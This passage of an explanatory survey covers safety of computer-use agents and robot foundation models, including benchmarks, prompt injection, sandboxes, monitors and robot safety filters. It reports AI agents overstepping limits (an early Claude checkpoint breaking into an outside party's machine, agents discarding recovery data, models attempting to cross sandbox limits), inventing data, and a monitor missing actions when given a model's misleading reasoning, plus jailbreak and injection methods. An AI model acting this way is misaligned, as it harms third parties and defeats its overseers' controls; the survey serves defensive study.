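Claude Opus 4 intended undesirable actions in 63.3% of tasks, the lowest rate, and carried them out in 38.9%. For GPT-5, the rates were 85.5% and 45.5%. The small model Llama-3.2-11B carried out only 17.7% of the undesirable actions, mostly because it lacked the skill, but it intended them in 88.8% of tasks. Harm could therefore increase as agents become more capable, unless their judgement improves too.

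Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks to produce the behaviour reliably, so these rates do not reflect everyday use. The models tested also date from 2025 or earlier. Prompts telling the agent to consider safety and context, or to pause and reflect before acting, reduced the problem but left substantial risk.

Small changes in the wording of a harmless request can lead an agent to cause harm. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that rewords ordinary OSWorld tasks, runs an agent on each version and uses the result to improve the next wording. Every version must remain realistic and harmless in itself. In one case, the user wanted an account with limited rights for remote logins. The agent changed the login settings for the whole machine, which made every account easier to attack.

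The program found harmful behaviour by Claude 4.5 Haiku for up to 72.5% of its starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that used several applications. It kept rewording requests to provoke harm, so these figures measure how easily such wordings can be found, not how often users write them. Jones and colleagues counted only cases in which the agent's written reasoning showed it deliberately working towards the harmful step, and excluded slips such as clicking "Delete" instead of "Save". More accurate clicking would therefore not have prevented the cases they counted.

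Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured task success and safety together in *BeSafe-Bench*. They used GPT-5 to add a risk to existing tasks, such as a chance to reveal confidential data, and recorded whether the agent finished the task and whether it caused the harm. The table gives the results for websites and phones. AWM is an agent that reuses workflows from past tasks, and AutoGLM is a smaller model built for phones.

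| Agent | Setting | Completed, safe | Completed, unsafe | Failed, safe | Failed, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Web | 9.6% | 14.9% | 15.4% | 60.0% |
| AWM | Web | 11.0% | 13.8% | 19.3% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | Phone | 19.2% | 7.5% | 60.0% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5 | Phone | 17.3% | 6.7% | 50.7% | 25.3% |
| AutoGLM | Phone | 1.3% | 1.3% | 40.8% | 56.6% |

On the web, GPT-5 did something unsafe in about three out of five tasks it completed, and 60% of its attempts were both unsuccessful and unsafe. Agents seem safer on phones partly because they often failed before reaching the dangerous step. The benchmark's most quoted figures, a best safe completion rate below 40% and unsafe completions in up to 41% of cases, come from its robot tasks.

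Web agents did worst in the management pages of an online shop, which contain confidential information, and they tended to post false or unauthorised content on forums. The exact rates are less certain because GPT-5 wrote the risky tasks, helped judge the results and was one of the models tested.

### Text that poses as instructions

In prompt injection, an agent obeys a stranger's text as if it came from the user. This is possible because one screen can mix material from both. Chen and colleagues call software "mixed-trust by default" and include compromised tools among the possible sources of a stranger's text.

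The model has to link every instruction to its author, much as it links the words "amount field" to a rectangle on the screen, so following an injected prompt is also a grounding failure. An agent that finds every button correctly can still fail in this way, and more accurate clicking would help it carry out a stranger's instruction.

Ignoring everything the user didn't write is no solution. An agent filing an expense claim should follow the company's rules when they say to enter taxi fares under "travel". It should not obey an email from an unknown sender asking for the user's bank details. Both are instructions in documents that the user never wrote. A suitable rule for an instruction x is

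follow x only if x ∈ A(author(x))

Here A is the set of matters the user lets a given author decide. For the company's rules, A includes how to fill in the form but not which files to delete. For the unknown sender, A is empty. The model can break the rule by attributing text to the wrong author or by giving the right author too much authority.

It is difficult for a model to tell from a screenshot who wrote an instruction and what that person is authorised to do. The developer's program marks where the user's message begins and ends, but the words inside an image have no such marks. An attacker can imitate a system warning or use a manager's name. Even if the model identifies a colleague correctly, that person may be allowed to change a budget but not to see the user's medical records.

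Prompt injection also differs from the careless work described above. The threat in Shayegani and colleagues' text file contained no instruction to the agent. The user asked the agent to post the file, and the agent did so without considering what was in it.

Developers measure resistance to prompt injection with an attack success rate, which is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts, by the formula for pass@k. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious page, a 1% success rate means about 100 successful attacks.

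An attack success rate measured with safeguards on describes the whole product rather than the model alone. Suppose a model follows 10% of injected instructions and a filter blocks 90% of injections. If the model's failures and the filter's were independent, 1% of injections would succeed. An attacker would look for wording that gets past both, so the real rate could be closer to 10%. Even if a test produces no successes in 300 attempts, the true rate could still be about 1%, and the result applies only to the kinds of attack the testers tried.

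### Misjudging what the environment is

In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed that an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6, a version saved during training, had broken into a stranger's computer in January. The model was doing a security exercise that required it to retrieve secret information from a target machine. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The model accidentally made the target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times, then found a machine belonging to an outside party and treated it as part of the exercise. It used a password from a file there to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and read one person's personal information. The model described its targets as part of the exercise in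 87% of its reasoning passages and raised the possibility that they were unrelated in only 1%. It never questioned whether it had permission. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out an attack.

An agent may act against a system even when it knows the system is real. In another incident that Anthropic reviewed, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company's website but assumed that the exercise included it, because the company's name was nearly identical to that of the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed the decision, the model acted against the site in about 69% of replays with the original evidence and 67% with an added record that the business was years old. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and nearly all of the remaining actions only read data.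 A more forceful prohibition in the user's message reduced it to zero. This model's mistake seems to have been mainly about whether it had permission to act.

Training may contribute to such mistakes, because agents practise on imitation websites that can look the same as real ones. In about one in 4,000 of Claude Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning attempts, the model excused reckless or dishonest actions by reasoning that it was in a simulation. These attempts were concentrated in a group of computer-use tasks, some of which were impossible to solve because of flaws in the environment. The model then resorted to actions such as inventing data or guessing large numbers of passwords. But Anthropic found no single cause of the behaviour in the real incidents, so the link to training remains a hypothesis.

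### Narrow permissions

According to SC Media, Ramy Rahman of the security company ArmorCode concluded that organisations should "stop treating the model itself as the primary security boundary". Permissions enforced outside the model still apply when it follows a stranger's instruction, or when it forgets a rule, as may have happened with Summer Yue's inbox.

Permissions are most useful when they prevent an agent from having a dangerous combination of abilities. To steal private data through prompt injection, an attacker needs an agent that reads the attacker's text, can access the data and can send it somewhere. If an agent that reads unknown websites has no access to the user's files, injected text can still mislead it but cannot make it send those files.

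This safeguard fails when the harmful action needs the same permission as the task. Sonnet 4.6 needed permission to upload code, and it leaked the key through an upload. A separate program that searches uploads for passwords and keys could have stopped the leak. In the remote-login example, the agent needed to edit the settings file, and permission to edit the whole file allows a change to all accounts as well as a change to one.

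Clicks are particularly hard to restrict because a pair of coordinates doesn't show what a click will do, whereas a program can check a command to delete a named file before it runs. Chen and colleagues note that commands are often easier to audit than clicks, although a single command usually has more direct power over files and networks.

How many more tasks an agent fails when it is limited to the visible interface depends on how it normally works. GPT-5.5 made meaningful use of code, files or programming interfaces in 103 of OSWorld 2.0's 108 tasks, and they were its main method in 77. Without them, it would have to find another approach to most of the benchmark, and it would fail any task it couldn't do through the visible interface.

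### Keeping untrusted text away from planning

A developer can also prevent text from strangers from reaching the part of the system that decides what to do:

1. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes the sequence of steps.
2. A second model, which cannot take actions, reads the emails and web pages. It may return only the kind of value that the plan asks for, such as an amount or a date.
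3. An ordinary program checks the value and inserts it into the planned step.

If an email tells the agent to forward the user's messages, the second model has no way to add that step to the plan.

However, many jobs require an agent to take instructions from what it reads. In OSWorld 2.0, 22 of the 108 tasks depend on following a guide, a video or an earlier piece of work, and ten include messages that change the task while the agent is working. A system that never let such material affect its plan would probably fail most of these tasks. A computer-use agent must also look at the screen to choose its next click, so developers can rarely set its entire plan in advance.

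A less strict design labels each piece of text with its source and lets the planner read it. For instance, the user could approve the company's expense rules as a source of instructions while treating incoming email as information only. This would let the model do more tasks, but it could still ignore the labels.

Neither design protects against false information. If a forged invoice contains the attacker's account number, the second model will return it as a valid account number and the program will insert it into a legitimate payment, so the attacker can redirect the money without giving the agent any instructions. To prevent this, the payment system would have to check the account against a list of known suppliers or ask the user to confirm it.

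### Confirmation before irreversible steps

Asking the user to confirm an action lets them stop a payment, a deletion or a message to the wrong recipient, whatever caused the agent to propose it. The request must state the action's effect, such as "Pay 42 dollars to this account", because a user can't tell what "Allow a click at (512, 371)?" would do. Where possible, the program running the agent should write the request from the actual action, since a misled agent could describe a harmful action as harmless.

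Each confirmation also interrupts the work. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 482 commands per OSWorld 2.0 task. If 2% of them needed approval, the user would get about ten requests per task. An agent working overnight would stop at the first request, and the task would be unfinished in the morning.

When confirmation requests are frequent, people have good reason to stop reading them. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 20 seconds to read properly, a user spends more than five and a half hours reading for every harmful action they catch, so many would probably start approving everything. If confirmation requests cover 90% of harmful actions and the user notices half of those, 55% of harmful actions still go ahead. Requesting confirmation for fewer actions can therefore be safer if it leads people to read the requests they get.

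An on-screen warning gives no protection if the agent can dismiss it, so confirmations have to reach the user through a channel that the agent can't operate. In an OSWorld 2.0 task, GPT-5.5 repeatedly forced LibreOffice to close. When the program offered to recover the open document, the agent chose to discard the recovery data and clicked through the confirmation prompt that followed.

Some developers have another model review actions so that people have fewer to approve. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, auto mode checks proposed actions and blocks dangerous ones. Anthropic tested this reviewer on the records of three of the security incidents. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of an internal research model's, perhaps because that model's work looked like a normal exercise. In limited replays, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack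 on the real company after being blocked, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar. After three blocked actions in a row, auto mode asks the user, so protection again depends on the user reading the request.

The agent's own explanation can mislead a reviewer. A different Anthropic monitor, which examines records afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when given the model's reasoning, which included claims that everything was simulated, and about half without that reasoning. But the same monitor would probably have missed the research model's incident if that model had not described the harm it had caused, so hiding the reasoning isn't always better.

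### Sandboxes

A sandbox is an isolated computer or account with restricted access to files and networks. It limits the damage an agent can do through carelessness or by following injected instructions. When Shayegani and colleagues asked agents to reserve an impossible 20,000 gigabytes of disk space, some ran powerful disk commands that left the virtual machine unable to start. The same commands could have made all the files on a user's own laptop inaccessible.

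Isolation also prevents much useful work. An agent can rename photographs or analyse a spreadsheet in a sealed environment, but it can't submit an expense claim without access to the real portal. It could do most of the work by preparing the claim, but a person would have to submit it. Every connection the developer opens so that the agent can finish such tasks itself also gives a mistaken or misled agent a way to affect something outside the environment.

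The sandbox must also be set up correctly. In all four incidents that Anthropic reviewed, the models had internet access they were not supposed to have, and the company believes that working isolation would have prevented every incident. The instructions may have made matters worse, because a model that has been told it is offline has a reason to treat any machine it can reach as part of the exercise. Testing the connection from outside before the agent starts is safer than relying on a prompt that tells the agent it is offline.

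An agent may also try to escape its sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in. Anthropic created simulated programming and data tasks that a model could not complete without probing or crossing the sandbox's limits. Claude Sonnet 4.6 tried to cross them in 70% of runs, Mythos 5 in 59%, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none. Newer models tried much less often, but an automated tester designed these tasks to provoke such attempts, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often agents try to escape during ordinary work.

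### Undo

Version histories, backups and snapshots let a user reverse a mistake that the other safeguards missed. They reduce the number of tasks the agent completes only slightly, because it doesn't have to stop or give up any tools. Chen and colleagues point out that two actions may allow the same work but differ in how easily somebody can reverse the result. For example, an agent can clear a file from a folder by moving it to the recycle bin or by permanently erasing it, but the user can easily recover the file only if it is in the recycle bin.

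Restoring a snapshot also removes correct work done after the error. If an agent damages a file at step 50 and finishes at step 318, returning to the state before the error discards up to 268 later steps. Keeping a separate version history for each file avoids much of this loss, but the histories take more storage and are harder to combine when several applications share the same data.

Undo can't retrieve anything that has already left the system. The owner of a leaked key can cancel it, but can't take back data that someone has already read with it. Users also have to notice a problem before they can undo it. Sonnet 4.6's upload met every visible requirement, so a user would have had no obvious reason to look for a leaked key. An agent can also destroy what is needed for recovery, as GPT-5.5 did with LibreOffice's recovery data, so backups should be stored where the agent has no permission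 to change them.

Delaying an action can give the user time to cancel it. If a mail program holds every message for ten minutes, the user can still stop one addressed to the wrong person. The same delay would do little harm to an expense claim, but it would make the agent miss a ticket sale that closes in five minutes. Holding messages helps only if somebody checks the queue before they go out.

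## Safety when the model controls a robot

A robot can cause injuries that nobody can undo, such as a burn or a broken finger, whereas a user can often restore a deleted file. Safeguards for a robot have to work before or during a movement, and the right one depends on the hazard.

Engineers can describe collisions with geometry and mechanics. Whether a robot arm will hit somebody depends on positions and speeds, and how badly it hurts them depends largely on the force and the area of contact. Other hazards depend on what the objects are and who is nearby. A robot that leaves a pan of hot oil at the edge of a low table touches nobody and uses little force, but a child could pull the pan down.

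Researchers call avoiding such hazards semantic safety. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), Google DeepMind's report on an earlier robot model, describes the list of commonsense constraints involved as practically endless. The model reasons about these constraints, while separate low-level systems prevent collisions.

### Testing whether models recognise danger

Google DeepMind tests semantic safety with a family of benchmarks called ASIMOV. The original version, in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), included questions based on hospital injury records. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4 Turbo gave the desired answer about 90% of the time, compared with 49% for random answers.

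ASIMOV-2.0, released later in 2025, added limits for particular robots, such as how hard an arm may press, and videos of developing hazards. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, models did better on written descriptions than on video and reasoned poorly about the limits of a specific robot body. Models small enough to run on the robot also did worse than large ones in a data centre. A developer may therefore have to choose between the better judgement of a large model and the faster response of a small one on the robot.

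Google DeepMind (2026) introduced ASIMOV-Agentic in July. It tests, among other things, whether a robot's reasoning model refuses unsafe commands and reports when a task is impossible, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, from November 2026, contains dangerous requests disguised as acceptable ones.

News reports disagree about the ASIMOV-Jailbreak results. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) says that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted 99.5% of jailbreak attempts, up from 82% for its predecessor. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* gives 98.8% and 73.5%, based on 1,500 prompts. Both sets of figures come from Google. Even at 98.8%, about 18 of 1,500 disguised requests would succeed, and an attacker can keep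 trying.

Newer models don't always make safer choices. Han, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Before We Trust Them*, gave five language models a written description of a fire and asked which of four directions to take. The hard version also mentioned important thesis documents elsewhere in the building. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit in all 100 attempts, but the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in only 67, heading for the documents in 32 and a server room in one. GPT-5 always chose the exit, GPT-4o chose it 98 times, and the small model Llama-3-8b chose it 46 times.

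The newer Gemini model was much better at some other tasks. It drew a valid route through a hard map in 73 of 100 attempts, while its predecessor never did. A developer who upgraded because of the map results would have got a model that was worse in the fire scenario. The 100 attempts all used the same hard scenario, so they show how consistently each model handled that prompt, not how it would behave in a range of emergencies. The tests didn't involve a robot, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

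### Rules that cover the whole movement

A robot can reach a safe final state in an unsafe way, so recognising a danger in a description is only part of the problem. Suppose its gripper drops a mug from 20 centimetres above the counter, and the mug happens to land upright. The final scene looks the same as if the robot had put the mug down gently, but the mug fell for about 0.2 seconds and hit the counter at about two metres a second.

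A temporal rule can catch this because it applies to every step of the trajectory. The rule "never release an object unless it is supported" is

□(Release → Supported)

The box means "at every step" and the arrow means "if this, then that". A program that records 20 steps a second finds a step where Release is true and Supported is false, so the robot broke the rule at that step, wherever the mug ends up.

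Some rules connect moments that are far apart. A robot that has touched raw chicken should not touch a clean plate until someone has washed its gripper:

□(TouchRaw → (¬TouchClean U Washed))

Here ¬ means "not" and U means "until". No single image can show whether touching the plate is safe, because that depends on what the gripper touched earlier. Strictly, U also requires the washing to happen eventually, so a robot that touched the chicken and then stopped would break the rule. A practical version has to allow runs that end before the robot touches anything clean.

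*SAFEMANIP* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) turned 20 such rules into automatic monitors for simulated robots. The rules fall into eight categories and are based partly on American workplace-safety and food-hygiene guidance.

| Category | Example of a rule |
|---|---|
| Collision and contact | Don't strike nearby objects |
| Grasp stability | Hold an object steadily until releasing it |
| Release stability | A released object must come to rest |
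| Cross-contamination | After touching raw food, touch nothing clean until washing |
| Start of an action | Don't put a pan on an occupied burner |
| Mechanisms | If a closing door hits something, pull back and reopen it |
| Containment | Poured water must end up in the cup |
| Enclosures and access | Reach into a drawer only when it is fully open |

The rules refer to properties such as "raw" or "fragile" instead of individual objects. A catalogue assigns 60 properties to 262 kinds of objects and kitchen fixtures, so a single rule for raw food applies to both chicken and fish.

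### Successful runs that break a rule

Huang and colleagues tested seven policies, including OpenVLA, π0, π0.5 and two versions of Nvidia's GR00T. Five of them attempted 50 kitchen tasks from RoboCasa365, and all seven attempted the 40 tasks in LIBERO's four main suites, with 50 runs per task. Depending on the policy, 29% to 42% of runs on RoboCasa365 broke at least one rule, compared with 3% to 27% on the simpler LIBERO tasks.

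Some of those runs completed the task, so an ordinary benchmark would have counted them as successes. To compare policies fairly, the team divided violations by the occasions on which a rule applied, such as each time the robot released an object. This prevents a robot that barely moves from seeming safe. Failed runs had 1.7 to 7 times as many violations per occasion as successful ones, but successful runs still had between 0.7 and 4.1 violations per 100 occasions. In tasks that involved plating and serving food, successful runs had about ten violations per 100 occasions, compared with six for the average run.

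The share of RoboCasa365 runs with a safety violation rose from 12% for single actions to 60% for the longest tasks. Part of the increase arose because longer tasks give a robot more chances to break a rule, but the rate of violations per chance also more than doubled.

Huang and colleagues conclude that on complex tasks the most capable policies can be the least safe. Their evidence is weak because it rests on a correlation across only five policies that was not statistically significant. On LIBERO, the more successful policies were clearly safer. A better-supported finding is that GR00T N1.5 committed about five violations per 100 occasions overall under each of three training methods, even though its success rate ranged from 17.8% to 54.7%.

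The monitors seem to be accurate. In the RoboCasa365 tasks, they flagged 0.73% of the rule checks in human demonstrations, compared with 6.6% for the policies. A human reviewer agreed with all 81 violations they found in the demonstrations on both benchmarks. But the monitors read exact positions and contacts from the simulator. On a real robot, cameras and touch sensors would have to estimate these, and errors in the estimates would cause false alarms and missed violations.

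### A filter between the model and the motors

A monitor that works from recordings can only report a violation, whereas a filter can change a movement before the robot makes it. One common method uses a control barrier function, a number that stays positive as long as the robot is safe. To keep a robot at least d_min away from a person, it can simply be the remaining safety margin:

h = d − d_min

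where d is the current distance. The filter allows a movement only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes, and the gain α controls how quickly the robot may use it up. If the policy proposes the movement u_policy, the filter finds the closest movement u that meets this condition:

u* = argmin ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh

Suppose a person stands 0.5 metres from the robot, the minimum distance is 0.2 metres and the gain is 1 per second. The margin is 0.3 metres, so the robot may approach at no more than 0.3 metres a second. If the policy proposes approaching at 0.2 metres a second, the filter changes nothing. If it proposes 0.8 metres a second towards the person and 0.4 sideways, the filter reduces the approach speed to 0.3 and does not change the sideways speed.

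The limit falls as the robot gets closer to the person. At 0.3 metres it is 0.1 metres a second, and at 0.2 metres it is zero. In continuous time, the robot can therefore approach this minimum distance but never cross it.

This calculation assumes that the person stands still. If they walk towards the robot at one metre a second, the robot has to back away at 0.7 metres a second to meet the same condition. An arm that can't move that fast, or has a wall behind it, has no safe movement left. Delay causes a similar problem, because in a tenth of a second the person walks ten centimetres, a third of the margin.

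*VLSA* (2025) adds a filter of this kind to existing VLAs without retraining them. Its system, AEGIS, uses vision and language to identify objects that are collision hazards, and changes the proposed movement only when it detects a possible violation. The paper describes the safety guarantee as strict and mathematically proven.

Such a proof covers only the hazards that the filter receives as input. If the vision system misses the person, the filter has no distance to put into the formula and passes the proposed speed of 0.8 metres a second to the motors. The robot crosses the 0.2-metre limit in less than 0.4 seconds and reaches the person in just over 0.6. The robot can also reach the person if the system places them 20 centimetres too far away, because the filter still calculates a distance of 0.2 metres when the actual distance is zero.

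A filter that changes one action in a block can also disrupt the rest of the movement, because the later actions then start from a different position than planned. *Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models via Constrained Flow Matching* (2026) instead applies the barrier condition while the model generates the block, so the later actions can account for the correction.

Google DeepMind's latest robot model, Gemini Robotics 2.5, also adjusts its movements around hazards while it works. According to NDTV's *Google Teaches Household Robots To Keep Children And Pets Safe*, the company found that this increased safe task completion by 33% around obstacles and 43% around people. Without the starting rates, these increases don't show how safe the robot is. If the 43% is a relative increase from 50%, for example, the robot would still fail to finish safely in more than a quarter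 of attempts near people.

Filters can also enforce some semantic rules. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that uses barrier functions for this purpose. For instance, a language model could specify that a hot pan must not pass over a child, and the filter would then treat the space above the child as an obstacle. The filter can enforce that boundary precisely, but only if the language model identifies the danger.

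### Training a policy to be careful

Developers can also train the policy itself to avoid harm. SafeVLA, a method that Borong Zhang and colleagues presented in 2025, does this with constrained reinforcement learning. The policy earns reward for completing tasks, and unsafe events such as collisions incur a separate cost. Training then aims for

maximum E[reward], subject to E[cost] ≤ b

where E is the average over many attempts and b is the highest average cost the developer will accept. In a common version of this method, training maximises the reward minus λ times the cost. It raises the weight λ while the average cost is above b and lowers it when the cost is below. This avoids having to guess a fixed penalty in advance. If the penalty is too small, the robot may accept collisions to finish faster, and if it is too large, the robot may hardly move.

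Training can teach habits that would be hard to write as a formula, such as carrying a full glass slowly through a crowded room. The policy can also plan its whole movement around a hazard, whereas a filter often has to correct the movement at the last moment. But the limit b applies to an average, so if a serious collision counts as 1 and b is 0.01, a policy that causes one serious collision in every 100 attempts satisfies the constraint. The average also covers only the training conditions, and the policy can be less safe in a new room or with a new camera position.

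Unsafe attempts are also expensive to collect on real robots. *SafeDojo* (2026) proposes training VLAs for safety inside a world model, where a collision does no damage. This works only if the world model predicts accidents correctly, but many world models overestimate how often a robot succeeds.

Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, describe the choice between safety training and a filter as a trade-off between coverage and enforcement. Safety training can influence behaviour in almost any situation but cannot guarantee safe behaviour in any particular one. A filter can enforce its rules every time, but only rules that somebody has written and the sensors can check. The paper is mainly about conversational systems, but the argument applies directly to robots. It supports using both, with a filter to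 prevent collisions and excessive force and training to handle hazards that nobody can list.

Telling a VLA to be careful does little to make it safer. When Huang and colleagues added a short safety instruction to the prompt of a GR00T policy, its success rate fell from 43.9% to 26.4%, while the share of runs with a violation fell only from 71.8% to 69.4%. A long list of rules reduced success to 6.9% and violations to 65.1%. The violation rates are much higher than in the team's main tests, so only the comparison between prompts is informative. The instructions mostly made the robot worse at the task, perhaps because its training contained none like them.

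### Manipulated images, text in view and harmful commands

The tests so far mostly involve accidental errors, but people can also deliberately make a robot act dangerously by interfering with what its cameras record, putting misleading text in front of it, or giving it a harmful command.

Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* describes tests by Robocurve in which robots exceeded an accepted risk threshold 27% of the time. When the testers deliberately blurred the camera images, the figure rose to 88%. In one test, they told a robot to stab "the object that isn't the bread" when the other object was a baby doll. The news report gives neither the models nor the number of trials, so these rates are weak evidence about robots in general. A dirty lens can blur images just as an attacker can, so this is a problem in ordinary use too.

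An attacker can also design an image or a printed pattern to mislead a model. Training on altered images can help against the kinds of alteration it includes, but probably less against new ones. A second sensor of a different type is a stronger defence against collisions, because a pattern that confuses a camera usually doesn't change the distance a laser scanner measures. But measuring distance doesn't help the robot tell medicine from sweets.

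Text in a robot's view can act as a prompt injection, just as text on a screen can, and a person can plant it without access to any account by leaving a note on a table. Ignoring all written text would be unsafe, since a robot should slow down for a "wet floor" sign. A developer can let signs make the robot more cautious but have it accept new tasks only from authenticated users. The model could still misapply this rule, so limits on which rooms the robot enters and on its speed and force should not depend on the model.

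A harmful command can sound harmless. Lindahl (2025), in an article for Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute, describes tests in which language models overwhelmingly approved a command for a robot to take away a person's wheelchair, crutch or cane. Moving a wheelchair can be helpful if its owner is in bed and asks for more space, so filtering for dangerous words would not separate harmful commands from helpful ones. The robot needs information about who is asking and what the owner wants. Several models also approved of brandishing a kitchen knife to intimidate office workers, a request that should have been easy to refuse.

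A supervising model such as Argon can reject many such commands before the arm moves, but it may miss a request that someone has split into harmless-looking steps, such as putting a can on the stove and later turning on the burner. Checking each new step against the whole trajectory helps, for the same reason it helps with contamination.

### What standards and law require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. One part covers the robot and the other the complete installation, including tools and surroundings. The revision includes earlier guidance on robots that share a workspace with people. Such a robot can slow down and stop as people approach, or its maker can limit its force and pressure so that contact doesn't injure them.

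The required distances are larger than the barrier example suggests. Safety engineers commonly assume that a person walks at 1.6 metres a second. If a robot needs half a second to detect the person and stop, the person covers 0.8 metres in that time. The robot's own movement and measurement errors add to the distance needed. A margin of 0.3 metres would be far too small, so a robot working that close to people would have to limit the force of any contact instead.

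These rules fit learned policies quite well in one respect, because they apply to the robot's movement however the controller chooses it. A factory can pair a VLA with a certified scanner that stops the arm. Certifying the VLA itself as the safety system is much harder. Important safety functions on industrial robots typically have to fail dangerously less than once in a million hours. If a vision model missed one person in 1,000 and ten people approached the robot each hour, it would miss somebody about every 100 hours. Not every miss would lead to an injury, but that rate is 10,000 times the limit. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop when they detect people is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

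ISO 10218 also requires a risk assessment of the intended use and foreseeable misuse. This is manageable for a robot that only sorts car panels, but a VLA accepts almost any instruction, so nobody can assess every task in advance. An operator can restrict the robot to a list of assessed tasks, but this gives up much of the flexibility of a foundation model. *ARC* similarly points out that ASIMOV-Agentic tests how a model behaves but doesn't determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

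Robots that must actively keep their balance need different rules because an ordinary emergency stop can cut power to the motors, and a humanoid that loses power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. ISO has been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots of this kind. ISO 10218 does not cover home robots, and the existing standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014, long before the first VLAs.

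The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires the control system of machinery with "self-evolving" behaviour to keep the machine within its defined task and movement space. If a safety function itself relies on self-evolving machine learning, an independent body must assess it before sale. It is less clear how this applies to a VLA that learned its behaviour before sale but whose parameters stay fixed afterwards. A manufacturer may be able to avoid the independent assessment by using conventional safety functions that don't rely on the VLA, but these leave semantic hazards mostly uncovered.

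There is still little public evidence about accidents with foundation-model robots. Yang and colleagues cite a Unitree H1 humanoid that lost control during testing in July 2025 and damaged equipment. Reports attributed the incident to a malfunction. The driverless taxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco is a clearer case of a wrong decision. It pulled over after a collision, which is normally safe, but a fixed rule to do so would have caused the same injury. The taxi's operator paid a settlement of several million dollars.
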